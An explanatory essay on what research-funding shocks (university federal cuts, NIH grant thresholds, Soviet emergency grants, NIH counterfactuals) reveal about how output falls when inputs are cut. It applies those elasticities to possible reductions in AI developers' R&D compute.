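# What science funding shocks reveal about research output when inputs are cut

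## Research inputs, output and sudden cuts

Economists of science study how money, people and equipment turn into discoveries. Much of their best evidence comes from funding shocks, which are sudden changes in research money that do not result from the quality of the research. For example, laboratories may lose their grants because a legislature cut an agency's budget. These episodes bear on how much less any research organization would discover, and for how long, if it lost half or nine-tenths of an input.

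The question now also matters for artificial intelligence (AI). Leading AI developers use very large amounts of computing power, or compute, for research, and some of their leaders want to slow that research down. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. No leading developer has yet lost nine-tenths of its compute, so the nearest evidence comes from scientists who lost other research inputs.

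### Production functions and large cuts

A research production function is an equation that relates an organization's yearly research output to its inputs. These are commonly labor (L), equipment (K) and the stock of existing knowledge (A) that new work builds on.

Output per year = c × L^a × K^b × A^k

The constant c covers everything the equation leaves out, such as good management. Each exponent is an elasticity, the percentage change in output for a 1% change in that input with the others held fixed. In *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science*, the elasticity of the number of papers with respect to the size of a public grant is 0.43, so a 10% larger grant yields about 4% more papers. For AI, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation in which software progress varies with labor to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45.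 The two inputs multiply because each limits the other. Researchers without compute cannot learn which of their ideas work, and chips are little use to a company with no ideas to test.

When one input changes and the rest hold still, the other terms cancel. What is left is a rule for a cut of any size:

Remaining output = (remaining input share)^elasticity

At an elasticity of 1, output is proportional to the input, so halving the input leaves 50% of output and a 90% cut leaves 10%. At an elasticity of 0.5, output is proportional to the square root of the input, so the same two cuts leave 71% and 32%.

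| Input that remains | Elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 71% | 59% | 50% |
| 10% | 56% | 32% | 18% | 10% |

Multiplying the elasticity by the size of the cut works for cuts of a few percent but is far off for large ones. At an elasticity of 0.5, it puts the loss from a 90% cut at 45%, while the rule with the exponent gives 68%.

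The error comes from the difference between marginal and average returns. The average return is total output divided by total input, while the marginal return is the extra output from the last unit of input. In the equation above, the marginal return equals the elasticity times the average return, so at an elasticity of 0.5 the last dollar produces half as much as the average dollar. A small cut therefore reduces output only slightly. Deeper cuts remove units that contribute more, and once only a tenth of the input is left, the marginal return is about 3.2 times what it was at the start. Estimates of average returns don't show the effect of cutting government funding either. In *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, Clancy discusses a calculation by the economists Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers in which a dollar of research and development (R&D) brings several dollars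 of benefit on average. He points out that the calculation combines all R&D, so it doesn't show whether government funding has higher or lower returns.

The rule also assumes that the elasticity stays the same however little of the input is left, which small cuts can hardly test. Suppose instead that output is proportional to 1/(0.5/L + 0.5/K), with both inputs starting at 1. This equation also has an elasticity of 0.5 at the starting point, and after a 10% cut in equipment the two equations give nearly the same output, 94.9% and 94.7% of the original level. After a 90% cut they give 32% and 18%. The equations differ in their elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one input can replace another. In the second equation, extra labor is a poorer replacement for missing equipment. Anyone who uses the result of a modest budget cut to predict the effect of a tenfold one has to assume a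 value for the elasticity of substitution, because it can't be estimated from the modest cut.

If the rate of discovery falls to 32% of its previous level and stays there, an organization needs about 3.2 times as long to make the same progress. This slowdown factor is exact only if nothing else changes. Work already under way can keep output up for a while after a cut, and discoveries not made this year are missing from the stock of knowledge in later years, so the loss can start late and continue after the cut ends.

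### Why economists look for sudden shocks

Comparing well-funded researchers with poorly funded ones overstates the elasticity of output with respect to funding, because money goes to people who are already doing well. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007) describes this problem for grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research. Able and motivated scientists win more grants, but they would also publish more without them, and a promising idea may lead to well-cited papers whoever pays for it. Comparing one field over time has a similar problem if agencies raise the field's budget just after a breakthrough.

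A funding shock helps show how money affects research output when its cause lies outside the laboratory. Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, urge agencies to compare the scientists, institutions or fields that receive money with control groups that do not. Economists have three main ways of finding a fair control group.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in output of a group that lost funding with the change in a similar group that did not. This removes the effect of fixed differences between the groups. An event study makes the same comparison for each year before and after the cut, which shows whether the groups were already diverging and whether the loss of output grows or fades.

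Some agencies rank applications by score and fund them from the top until the money runs out. Economists can then compare applicants just above and just below the cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity. These applicants are nearly alike, so a later gap in their output is probably due to the grant.

A third approach uses funding that is divided by a formula fixed in advance, based, for example, on a region's population or an institution's past share. When the national total changes, some recipients gain or lose far more than others for reasons unrelated to their recent work, and economists compare the two groups.

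All three methods can give misleading estimates of a cut that hits everyone at once. Jacob and Lefgren note that their funding-line estimates combine the effect of the money with researchers' ability to find it elsewhere, and that they describe only applicants near the line. A rejected applicant can turn to another funder, but a whole field that loses its budget has fewer alternatives, so these estimates may understate the effect of a broad cut. Difference-in-differences can overstate it. If scientists who lose their posts move to the unaffected group and publish there, the gap between the groups widens by more than science as a whole has lost.

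### What publications, citations and patents measure

Discovery can't be measured directly, so these studies use publications and citations as proxies. Publication counts measure how much researchers write up. Publications are easy to date and attribute, but counting them gives trivial and important papers the same weight. The counts are also a poor gauge of total science because the number of journals limits how many papers can appear. Citations add a rough measure of how much other researchers use a paper. The choice between the two measures can change the sign of a result. In *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science*, the elasticity with respect to a researcher's total funding is 0.33 for the quantity of papers and minus 0.11 for their quality.

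Patents come closer to practical use, but counting only grantees' own patents would miss most of the influence their research has on private-sector patents. Sampat, in *Taking Stock*, a review of research on medical funding, cites a finding that 8% of NIH grants lead directly to a patent, whereas 31% produce an article that a private-sector patent cites. Patents also suit some fields much better than others. Adda, Oliboni and Ottaviani (2023) found that grants substantially raised publications across disciplines but had a significant effect on patenting only in technology. Sampat also points out that a patented drug does not necessarily improve health. The citation links behind many of these estimates still need checking.

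Another difficulty is that the benefits of research can take many years to appear. Azoulay and Li cite a heat-resistant bacterium that scientists found in Yellowstone National Park with money from the US National Science Foundation, and described in 1969. In the 1980s, its enzyme became the basis of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. A study that followed the original grant for five years would have recorded only a paper about a microbe. Studies of cuts also miss such delayed benefits, so they are likely to understate losses of exploratory work. Most of them also concern medicine, where grants, papers, patents and drugs are unusually easy to link.

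Software efficiency is a more direct but noisy measure of progress in AI research. It is how much capability a model gains per unit of training compute, and better algorithms or data raise it. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so doubling software efficiency and tripling training compute raises effective compute sixfold. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, gives a best guess that software efficiency rises about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The interval is wide partly because developers often keep their training compute secret, and partly because they can tune models to do well on the tests used to measure capability. Outsiders could therefore be sure that the pace had changed after a fall in compute only if the change were large.

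### Compute in an AI company

Analysts measure the compute used for a single model in arithmetic operations, and a company's total supply in chips, usually Nvidia's H100. They convert other chips into "H100-equivalents". Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI at the end of 2025, roughly 17 times its supply two years earlier, and about 1.2 million for Anthropic.

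Developers use that supply mainly for experiments, final training runs, generating artificial training data, and training models that are never released. In experiments, researchers train many trial models, most of them small, to find out which ideas work. Final training runs produce the models that the company releases, and they take less than most people suppose. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated their share of R&D compute spending at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024 and, over slightly later periods, at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to the other three uses. These are shares of spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the gap between final runs and the rest is probably smaller in operations performed.

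A newer use of compute is running AI agents, programs that write code, start experiments and read the results with little supervision. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven R&D took about 12% of its AI R&D compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This use makes labor and equipment harder to separate in a production function, because the same chips supply both.

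The fourth use is serving customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, Downing reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

The split between R&D and customers matters because a cut in compute may not fall evenly on both. If a company spends half its compute on each and protects its customers' share, losing a quarter of the total halves its R&D compute, and losing half stops R&D entirely. A production function for research therefore has to use the compute that reaches researchers, and the company's total can be a poor guide to that amount.

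Four kinds of event could bring such a reduction about, and they would bite in different places.

The first is an agreement among developers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that they adopt common limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models' behavior well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) offered, on behalf of Anthropic, to work with OpenAI on shared measures. The limits would rest partly on how well a model predicts text, so they would constrain results and cut compute only indirectly. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would act on compute itself. In their example, a company lowers the share of its compute that goes to making models more capable from 66% to 20%, and gives 51% to customers. The company's total compute stays the same, but capabilities research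 keeps only 30% of its former compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, that would leave 55% of its output. Anthropic's own reason to favor compute as a lever is that outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to AI research.

Regulation could impose a similar limit on developers that would never sign an agreement. The evaluation group METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that growth in R&D compute explains enough of the acceleration to bring AI's share below half, and that this strengthens the case for rules restricting it.

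AI developers could also lose access to chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies, so they could lose compute through a cloud company's decision as well as through a shortage or an export ban. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied developers had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a developer with money could outbid other users for some of the rest, at least for a time.

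Finally, developers could run out of money. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Developers often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers will want it, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains, and buying too much erodes their margins. Investors who lost patience could force cuts within a few quarters. The company would then have a strong incentive to keep the chips that earn revenue and cut the compute it uses for experiments.

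## When lost funding is replaced

A legislature can halve a research program's budget while the scientists who depended on it lose only a seventh of their money. Some have years left on their current grants, and others apply to a different agency, a foundation or a company. The estimated elasticity therefore differs greatly depending on whether the loss of papers is divided by the announced cut or by the funding researchers actually lost.

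### Federal cuts at 22 universities

In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues (2023) traced federal funding to individual researchers. They used grant records from 22 US research universities for 2001 to 2017, which list everyone paid from a research grant, and linked these people to tax records, patents and biomedical papers. They treated each federal assistance program, such as the one for cardiovascular disease research, as a narrow field.

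Babina and colleagues counted a field as cut if its federal funding had been fairly stable for two years, then fell by at least 40% in one year and later returned to its old level. They compared the 61 fields that met these conditions with 210 fields that never had so large a fall. They assigned researchers to a field if it had provided more than half of their funding, which gave about 1,300 affected researchers and 16,700 unaffected ones.

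These cuts had little to do with the quality of the science. Interviews and case studies suggested that agencies typically raised one program's budget in a given year and took the money from others. Babina and colleagues also checked whether the affected fields were running out of ideas. Private firms produce most patents and high-tech startups, so if a field were in decline, both should fall across the whole economy, but neither changed after the cuts.

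Federal money for the affected fields fell by about 50% and recovered within three years. The researchers' own federal spending fell by 28% and stayed down longer, partly because a laboratory that has lost its graduate students to other projects can't restart as soon as the money returns. Their total funding fell by only 14%.

About 80% of the research money in the sample was federal. A 28% fall in federal money would on its own have cut the total by about 22%, but other money replaced roughly a third of the loss. Private funding rose by 15% on average, which could be due to chance, but by 29% in fields where private sponsors were already active. State governments, foreign governments and the universities themselves did not fill the gap.

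The timing of grants also protected some researchers. Most grants run for three to seven years, so people who had won one recently did not need new money in the year of the cut. Federal spending fell by about 20% among researchers whose awards were less than two years old, and by 39% among those with older awards. Babina and colleagues conclude that researchers without a recent award drove all the effects. Their figures support this for patents and startups, but less so for publications, which fell by 13% among researchers with recent awards and 19% among the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

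Holding several grants helps in the same way, because a laboratory can immediately move costs from one to another. *Science, Interrupted* finds that when NIH renewals arrived late, laboratories with other grants made smaller cuts in payments to employees.

### Which outputs fell and which rose

Publications fell by about 15% after the cuts, and faculty members accounted for the decline. The lost papers were mostly the kind that other scientists build on. Basic research papers fell by 26%, while applied papers fell by about 3%, a change indistinguishable from zero. Papers with above-median citations fell by 19%, compared with 12% for the rest. The number of papers later cited by patents rose by 29%.

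Babina and colleagues have weaker evidence for a fall in total publications than for falls in basic papers, highly cited papers and papers in leading journals. Their year-by-year estimates for all publications are noisy, and the overall fall is no longer statistically significant once they allow for researchers in the same department or field having good and bad years together. The other three falls are clearer year by year and remain significant after that adjustment.

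Researchers also became less likely to start companies. Babina and colleagues measured this by the chance of working at a brand-new high-tech firm, which fell by about 80% of its average. But that average is only 0.23% a year, or about three cases among 1,300 people, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The fall was clearest among graduate students and postdoctoral researchers.

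By contrast, the chance that a researcher appeared as an inventor on a patent roughly doubled, from the same low starting point. The extra patents tended to draw few citations and to matter to a narrow range of fields, and private firms were more likely to own them.

Of the three explanations Babina and colleagues consider, only a change in who owns the results fits all three findings. Federal agencies typically claim no rights to what a grant produces, so researchers can publish the results or start a company based on them. Sergey Brin and Larry Page, for example, developed the algorithm behind Google while working on a federal grant at Stanford. The other two explanations each conflict with a finding. If researchers had just become less productive for lack of money, patents should have fallen along with papers. Startups should have risen if private sponsors had only steered researchers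 toward applied work, because a startup needs an applied idea.

Companies that sponsor research negotiate for ownership of the results. In one contract with New York University's medical school, the company owns all the results and treats information about them as confidential. Among the patents that went to private firms, over 40% went to the firm that had funded the research, compared with the 1.6% expected from random matching.

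### Three elasticities from one cut

Running the rule for large cuts backward gives the elasticity that these falls imply:

Implied elasticity = ln(remaining publications) / ln(remaining input)

With 85% of publications remaining, the answer depends on which input goes in the denominator.

| Input | Fall after the cut | Implied elasticity of publications | Output left after a 90% cut in that input |
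|---|---|---|---|
| Federal money for the field | 50% | 0.23 | 59% |
| Researcher's federal money | 28% | 0.49 | 32% |
| Researcher's total funding | 14% | 1.08 | 8% |

The last column applies each elasticity to a far deeper cut than any in the data, so it shows how much the choice of elasticity matters and is not a forecast. The slowdown factor would be about 1.7 in the first row and 12 in the last. The first row is the right one for estimating what a government will lose by cutting one program. The last row comes closest to what happens when researchers have to do without the money.

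Even so, an elasticity of about 1 is an imprecise estimate of the effect of money on output. The 95% interval for the fall in total funding runs from about 1% to 26%, and the interval for the fall in publications runs from about 4% to 27%, so the data also fit elasticities well below 1 and well above it.

The source of the money changed along with the amount. A company that wants to keep results confidential may delay or prevent a paper that a federal agency would have allowed. Some of the research behind the missing papers may therefore have been done but not published, and the growth in patents suggests that some work continued in another form. Unpublished work of this kind makes the elasticity look too high, as does any extra money that went to the comparison group when agencies moved funds between programs.

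Work already in progress and benefits that would have appeared years later hide part of the loss, which makes the elasticity look too low. The data can't confirm whether these biases cancel out. If they roughly do, a 10% cut in researchers' total funding reduces output by about 10%, while a 10% cut in their federal funding reduces it by about 5%.

### Applicants near the funding line

Jacob and Lefgren's study of NIH grants seems to contradict this. The 2011 journal version covers applications for standard NIH research grants between 1980 and 2000 that scored close to the funding line. Winning a grant of roughly $1.7 million led to only about one additional publication over the next five years, a 7% increase.

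Jacob and Lefgren's reading is that applicants whom the NIH turns down usually find the money somewhere else, which shrinks the measured effect. As an approximation:

Measured effect = effect if nobody replaced the money × (1 − share replaced)

If a grant raises output by 35% and rejected applicants replace four-fifths of the money, the measured effect is 7%. It is also 7% if the grant raises output by 7% and they replace nothing. Publication counts alone can't distinguish these cases, but a cut that leaves nobody with an alternative would reduce output much more in the first.

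One test is to repeat the comparison where other funding is scarce. The Research Council of Norway is the main funder of every scientific discipline in the country, and Adda and colleagues found that one of its grants added about 5.1 articles in the second to fourth years after the application. Unsuccessful applications led to an average of 9.1 articles, so the grant increased output by 57%, about eight times the American increase.

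Emergency grants to Soviet scientists, who had few other sources of funding after their state collapsed, more than doubled publications. This result and the Norwegian one fit Jacob and Lefgren's explanation that researchers replace lost funding from other sources. But the Norwegian grants also differed from the American ones in size and covered more disciplines, so the whole difference can't be attributed to replacement. Results elsewhere are mixed. A study of a Dutch agency, reviewed by Adda and colleagues, found no effect from grants open to all disciplines, but grants for set themes raised publications.

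British data fit the replacement explanation less well. In *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, winners of early-career awards went on to receive much more research income than unsuccessful applicants, but they published no more papers and were cited no more often. If the unsuccessful applicants had replaced the money, the two groups' incomes should have been similar. More likely, money had little effect on how much these researchers published, perhaps because many junior scientists work with equipment and staff that a senior colleague pays for. The study adjusts for observed differences between winners and losers, which protects less well against hidden differences than comparing applicants just above and below a funding cutoff.

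In *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Rosenbloom, Ginther and colleagues (2015) accept that unsuccessful applicants find other money, but they give two more reasons why Jacob and Lefgren's estimate is small. First, the comparison group includes people who won the same kind of grant on a later attempt. Second, part of every grant goes to the university as overhead, which pays for facilities that unsuccessful applicants also use. This raises the output of both groups and narrows the gap between them.

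The estimated number of extra papers also depends on whose papers a study counts. Sattari, Bae and colleagues (2022), in *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, counted the papers of everyone who had ever worked on a laboratory head's NIH grants, including trainees who had since left. They found about 0.8 additional papers for each extra $100,000, more than 13 times as many per dollar as Jacob and Lefgren's figure implies. When they counted only papers that acknowledged the grant, the estimate fell to 0.12.

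The contrast is smaller in percentage terms. An extra $100,000 is about 28% of an average laboratory's yearly NIH funding, and 0.8 papers is about 3% of its yearly output, so the implied elasticity is only about 0.1. The broad count includes many papers that people would have written anyway with other money, so a low elasticity for one source of funds is compatible with a much higher one for all funds together. Without a funding shock to study, Sattari and colleagues compared each laboratory's output in years of higher and lower funding, and they acknowledge that the NIH may be able to identify laboratories that are about to become more productive.

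### Cutting one group and cutting everyone

Finding money elsewhere works much less well when everyone loses funding at once, for two reasons.

Replacement grants can displace funding for other scientists. Suppose ten scientists lose federal grants, and four of them then win grants of the same size from a foundation with a fixed budget. Those four grants would otherwise have gone to other scientists. A study of the ten would find that they replaced 40% of their losses, but science as a whole would have lost the full value of ten grants. The loss to scientists outside the ten is easy to miss if it is spread across thousands of people. Babina and colleagues measured what the affected researchers received from private sponsors, but their data don't show whether the sponsors raised their total spending or moved it from other scientists.

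Scale also limits how much lost funding private sponsors can replace. They supplied about 13% of the research money at the 22 universities. If every field had lost 28% of its federal funding at once, private funding would have had to almost triple to replace the full loss. Replacing even a third would have required an increase of about 60%. Private sponsors increased their funding by 29% in the fields where they were already active.

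Babina and colleagues estimate, with caveats, that if their results held for all US university researchers, the average cut would mean about 27,000 fewer papers, or 4% of the US total in biomedicine. The estimate assumes that everyone could find private money as easily as the 1,300 people they studied did, so it probably understates the loss from a cut across all fields.

Older evidence on whole university systems points the same way. Rosenbloom and colleagues describe a study by James Adams and Zvi Griliches, who compared research spending with publications at American universities between 1981 and 1993. System-wide, spending and papers grew roughly in parallel in most disciplines, which suggests an elasticity near 1. Comparisons between individual universities gave elasticities of about 0.4 in most cases and at most 0.9. The difference may arise because money spent at one university also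 helps researchers at others, a benefit that only the system-wide comparison includes. However, the system-wide figure came from inspecting graphs, and anything else that made both spending and papers grow would raise it.

Other funders may even withdraw when a government does. Rosenbloom and colleagues cite research on the life sciences in which federal and non-federal money were complements, meaning that universities with more of one attracted more of the other. Babina and colleagues found the opposite for individual researchers, at least in fields with active private sponsors. Both findings can be true, because a scientist who has lost a grant has reason to approach a company, while a foundation may prefer universities where federal money has already paid for the laboratories. Replacement by companies would dominate in an isolated cut, and withdrawal by other funders could matter more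 in a long, general one.

The economist Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that much public research spending raises scientists' pay, because the number of scientists grows slowly. A cut by all funders together, unlike an isolated cut, should therefore lower salaries and prices, so research should fall by less than the budget.

The same distinction applies to compute. A single AI developer that loses a cloud contract can look for another supplier, and developers under export restrictions have rented chips abroad or bought smuggled ones. If a treaty or a shortage hits all developers at once, they bid against each other for the same chips, and any that one developer gets are unavailable to the others. Under a treaty, falling prices would not help much either, since developers that had reached their legal limit could not use more chips. A rule that covered only the largest developers would fall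 between these cases, and its effect would depend on whether they could still buy computing time from the companies it left out.

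## Which research is lost first

Unless other money replaces lost funding, some research has to stop. The damage depends on how much the least valuable projects contribute and on whether anyone can identify them.

Suppose a laboratory runs ten projects that cost the same and will turn out to be worth 40, 20, 12, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 1 and 1, or 100 in total. It loses 40% of its budget and has to drop four. A director with perfect foresight drops the last four and loses 9. A director who picks at random loses 40 on average and has a 40% chance of dropping the best project. Under the rule for large cuts, the elasticity is about 0.18 for the first director and 1 for the second. The elasticity of an organization's output therefore depends partly on how well it chooses which projects to drop.

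Foresight helps less as a cut deepens. After a 90% cut, only the best project survives, so even a director with perfect foresight keeps just 40% of the original output. Extrapolating from the elasticity of 0.18 measured after the smaller cut would have predicted 65%.

If projects differ in cost, the director should rank them by value per dollar, so a laboratory whose best ideas are cheap to test loses less when its budget is cut. For the same reason, the effect of a compute reduction depends partly on how many important AI innovations needed little compute.

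The size of the budget before the cut matters too. If the laboratory had only ever had money for its two best projects, it would lose 20 out of 60 by dropping the weaker one. Well-funded organizations have usually already funded some of their weaker projects. In the analysis behind Marginal Revolution's *Is NIH funding seeing diminishing returns?* (2018), institutions received between $3 million and $440 million a year from the NIH, and those with more money produced fewer publications and citations per dollar. Large institutions may also do more expensive research, such as clinical trials, so the pattern doesn't show how much they would lose from a cut.

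### Soviet scientists after the collapse

The emergency grants to Soviet scientists provide much clearer evidence of how funding affects research when money is scarce. The financier George Soros paid for the grants after 1991, when many scientists went unpaid for months, and over 28,000 people received one. Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, used the program to measure the effect of funding on publications.

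Soros wanted to pay quickly, so his foundation let any scientist with at least three papers in approved journals since 1988 claim $500, about a year's salary. Of two scientists with three papers each and nearly identical records, one could qualify and the other miss out only because the first had published their earliest paper in 1988 and the second in 1987.

Many eligible scientists never applied, so crossing the 1988 line raised the chance of having a grant by only about 15 percentage points. It raised the number of papers published from 1994 to 1997 by about 0.4. If the grants caused the whole difference, each one added about 2.6 papers (0.4/0.15). Ganguli's 2011 draft of *Saving Soviet Science* gives a fuller calculation of 4.8 additional papers between 1994 and 2002, compared with 3.5 papers in total for scientists just below the line. The 2017 article likewise concludes that the grants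 more than doubled publications at the margin.

The draft puts the cost at about $100 per additional paper, against about $1.7 million in Jacob and Lefgren's study. That contrast exaggerates the difference in returns, because $500 paid for a year of a scientist's time in Russia and for very little in the United States. Still, the Soviet effect is large. If salaries had stayed at their 1993 level, an extra year's pay would have raised a scientist's income over nine years by about 11%, yet papers more than doubled, which rules out an elasticity below 1.

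A better explanation is that the grant decided whether some people remained scientists at all. In Ganguli's draft, it raised the share still publishing in 1998 to 2002 by 40 percentage points, from 50%. The Soviet state had already paid to train these scientists, so a small grant could keep a large earlier investment in use. In 1988, the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had about 27% of the world's scientists and engineers. Ganguli concludes that extra funding can have high returns when funding is low relative to the stock of human capital.

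Differences between places support this explanation. In Moscow, where scientists had better-paid alternatives outside science and more chances of other funding, the grant had no detectable effect on whether they stayed. Outside Moscow, the grant had a large effect on whether scientists stayed, and its effect on publications lasted longer.

It is more certain that the grants raised output than that they doubled it. Ganguli also compared everyone just above the eligibility line with everyone just below it, whether or not they received money, and found that those above it published about 20% more papers per year. That is a lower bound on the effect of a grant, since many people above the line received no grant. Both estimates apply to scientists who had published about three papers in six years, not to the leaders of Soviet science.

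These results also suggest that spreading a cut evenly works only while every project stays above the level at which people leave or work stops. If each of ten projects needs at least 70% of its budget to produce anything, cutting all ten by 40% eliminates all output, while dropping four at random preserves 60% of it on average.

### What a 40% smaller NIH would have dropped

The NIH is far from that level, so the question is what its lowest-ranked grants were worth. Pierre Azoulay, Matt Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat studied this in 2025, after the US administration proposed cutting the agency's budget by almost 40%. As Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, they used reviewers' scores for grants awarded from 1980 to 2007 to label the bottom 40% "at risk", then searched for links between those grants and later drugs.

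The 557 drugs were small-molecule medicines, mostly pills, that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2000 and 2023. The shares below come from MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*, and most of the counts come from Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025).

| Link between the drug and the NIH | Drugs | Share of 557 |
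|---|---|---|
| A patent acknowledges direct NIH support | 40 | 7.1% |
| A patent acknowledges support from an at-risk grant | 14 | 2.5% |
| A patent cites at least one NIH-funded paper | 331 | 59.4% |
| A patent cites at least one paper from an at-risk grant | 286 | 51.4% |
| At least a quarter of a patent's cited papers come from at-risk grants | 65 | 11.7% |

The 51.4% figure doesn't mean that half of these drugs would be missing, because a patent can cite a paper as background, and a company might have reached the same result without it. The figure would also be high even if patents were no more likely to cite at-risk papers than other NIH-funded papers. If 40% of NIH-funded papers came from at-risk grants and a drug's patents cited four NIH-funded papers at random, the chance that at least one came from an at-risk grant would be 87%. In the data, 286 of the 331 drugs with any citation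 to NIH-funded work, or 86%, had one to at-risk work.

Direct support is a rarer link, but it gives a better comparison between grants. At-risk grants supported 14 of the 40 drugs in that group, or 35%, which is close to their 40% share of all grants. With so few drugs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 50%. The data are therefore consistent with at-risk grants being as useful as the rest or less than half as useful. Clancy and his co-authors found no sign that drugs linked to at-risk grants were of lower quality than other drugs.

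The patents for Gleevec, a leukemia drug, cite at-risk research. The drug's developer, Brian Druker, told Fierce Biotech, in *'Alternative history' of the NIH shows how a 40% budget cut*, that the work would have been impossible without earlier NIH-funded discoveries, including that of the abnormal protein the drug blocks. His account is good evidence that Gleevec needed the NIH, but it doesn't show that Gleevec needed the particular grants that reviewers had ranked lowest.

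The study also undercounts benefits because it leaves out vaccines, gene therapies and other biological drugs, grants made after 2007, and discoveries that reached a patent only through a chain of later papers. Some scientists would have left research without an at-risk grant, and the study doesn't count their later work. But Jacob and Lefgren's results suggest that applicants without NIH money would have found some funding elsewhere, which would reduce the loss.

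The calculation also describes an agency that had always been smaller, not one that suddenly shrinks. NIH projects last about four years on average, so only about a quarter of the budget becomes available for new grants each year. An agency that had to save 40% within a year would fall short even if it made no new grants. It would have to reject excellent applications while continuing mediocre projects, and also cut some funding for projects already running. A sudden cut therefore probably loses more good research than the same cut applied strictly by rank.

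### How much less the next projects produced

If the NIH ranked projects well, those that narrowly missed funding should have been clearly worse than those it funded. Congress made a test possible in 2009, when it gave the NIH $10.4 billion in stimulus money to spend within two years, on top of an annual budget of $25 to $30 billion. The agency spent some of it on applications that reviewers had rated highly but that had missed the funding cutoff.

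Park, Lee and Kim (2014), in *Project Selection in NIH*, compared 2,790 stimulus projects with 9,866 projects funded from the NIH's regular budget under the same calls for applications. They counted the citations to each project's most-cited paper. The stimulus projects drew 9.9% fewer citations per project and 13.8% fewer per dollar. They were also 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper among the top 5% by citations, a substantial gap given that only about 7% of regular projects did so. After adjusting for differences between calls, the stimulus projects were no less likely to produce at least one paper.

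These figures give a rough elasticity, which is the marginal return divided by the average return. The stimulus projects, which were the marginal ones, produced about 86% as many citations per dollar as the average regular project, so the elasticity was about 0.86. In the ten-project example, where the director had perfect foresight, the marginal project was worth 1 and the average one 10, so the ratio was 0.1. Random choice would give a ratio of 1, so the NIH was much closer to random choice than to perfect foresight.

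The estimate could be off in either direction. Stimulus projects tended to start later and so had less time to collect citations, but the citation gap was as large or larger among projects that began in the same months. The stimulus was meant to create jobs, which may have influenced which applications the NIH picked. Some of these scientists would also have published without the grant. The gap almost vanished once Park and colleagues controlled for features such as team size and the institution's record of winning grants. They suggest that the NIH may be able to tell little about a project's promise beyond such visible signs.

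Patents show a similar pattern for research near the funding line. Committees of scientists rank NIH applications within a topic such as cell signaling, and each institute then funds the applications for its disease in order of those ranks. Of two equally good cancer applications, one may win money only because its committee received weaker applications about other diseases. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used this luck to compare research areas that received different amounts of money even though their applications near the line were equally good.

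An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to 2.3 additional patents by private companies in the affected area, or about one for every two or three grants. The estimate counts all company patents in the area, including those that don't cite NIH work, so the increase means that public money did not simply replace companies' own research. The extra money went to applications near the funding line, which NIH would drop first if its budget shrank, and it still produced a substantial number of patents.

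A simpler comparison between areas with more and less funding, using the same controls, gave 3.6 patents per $10 million. The gap between 3.6 and 2.3 could mean that grants near the funding cutoff are less productive than the rest, or that more money goes to areas that are about to do well anyway. Both estimates are uncertain.

Half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted. An institute that considered only its own disease when choosing cuts would therefore overlook about half of the lost patents.

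### How well reviewers' scores predict results

The most direct evidence on ranking comes from a 2015 study in which the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared reviewers' scores for about 130,000 NIH grants with what the grants produced. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, grants scored one standard deviation worse than the funded average had 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents. Sampat notes that the relationship held after Li and Agha controlled for signs of the applicant's prestige, so reviewers were not just rewarding reputation.

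Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data and drew a much less favorable conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants that scored in the best 20 percentiles, because the NIH now rarely funds anything outside that range. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity, and only grants in the best two percentiles clearly stood out. If the agency had funded half of these grants by score, a grant in the top half by citations would have had a 58% chance of being chosen, compared with 50% in a lottery.

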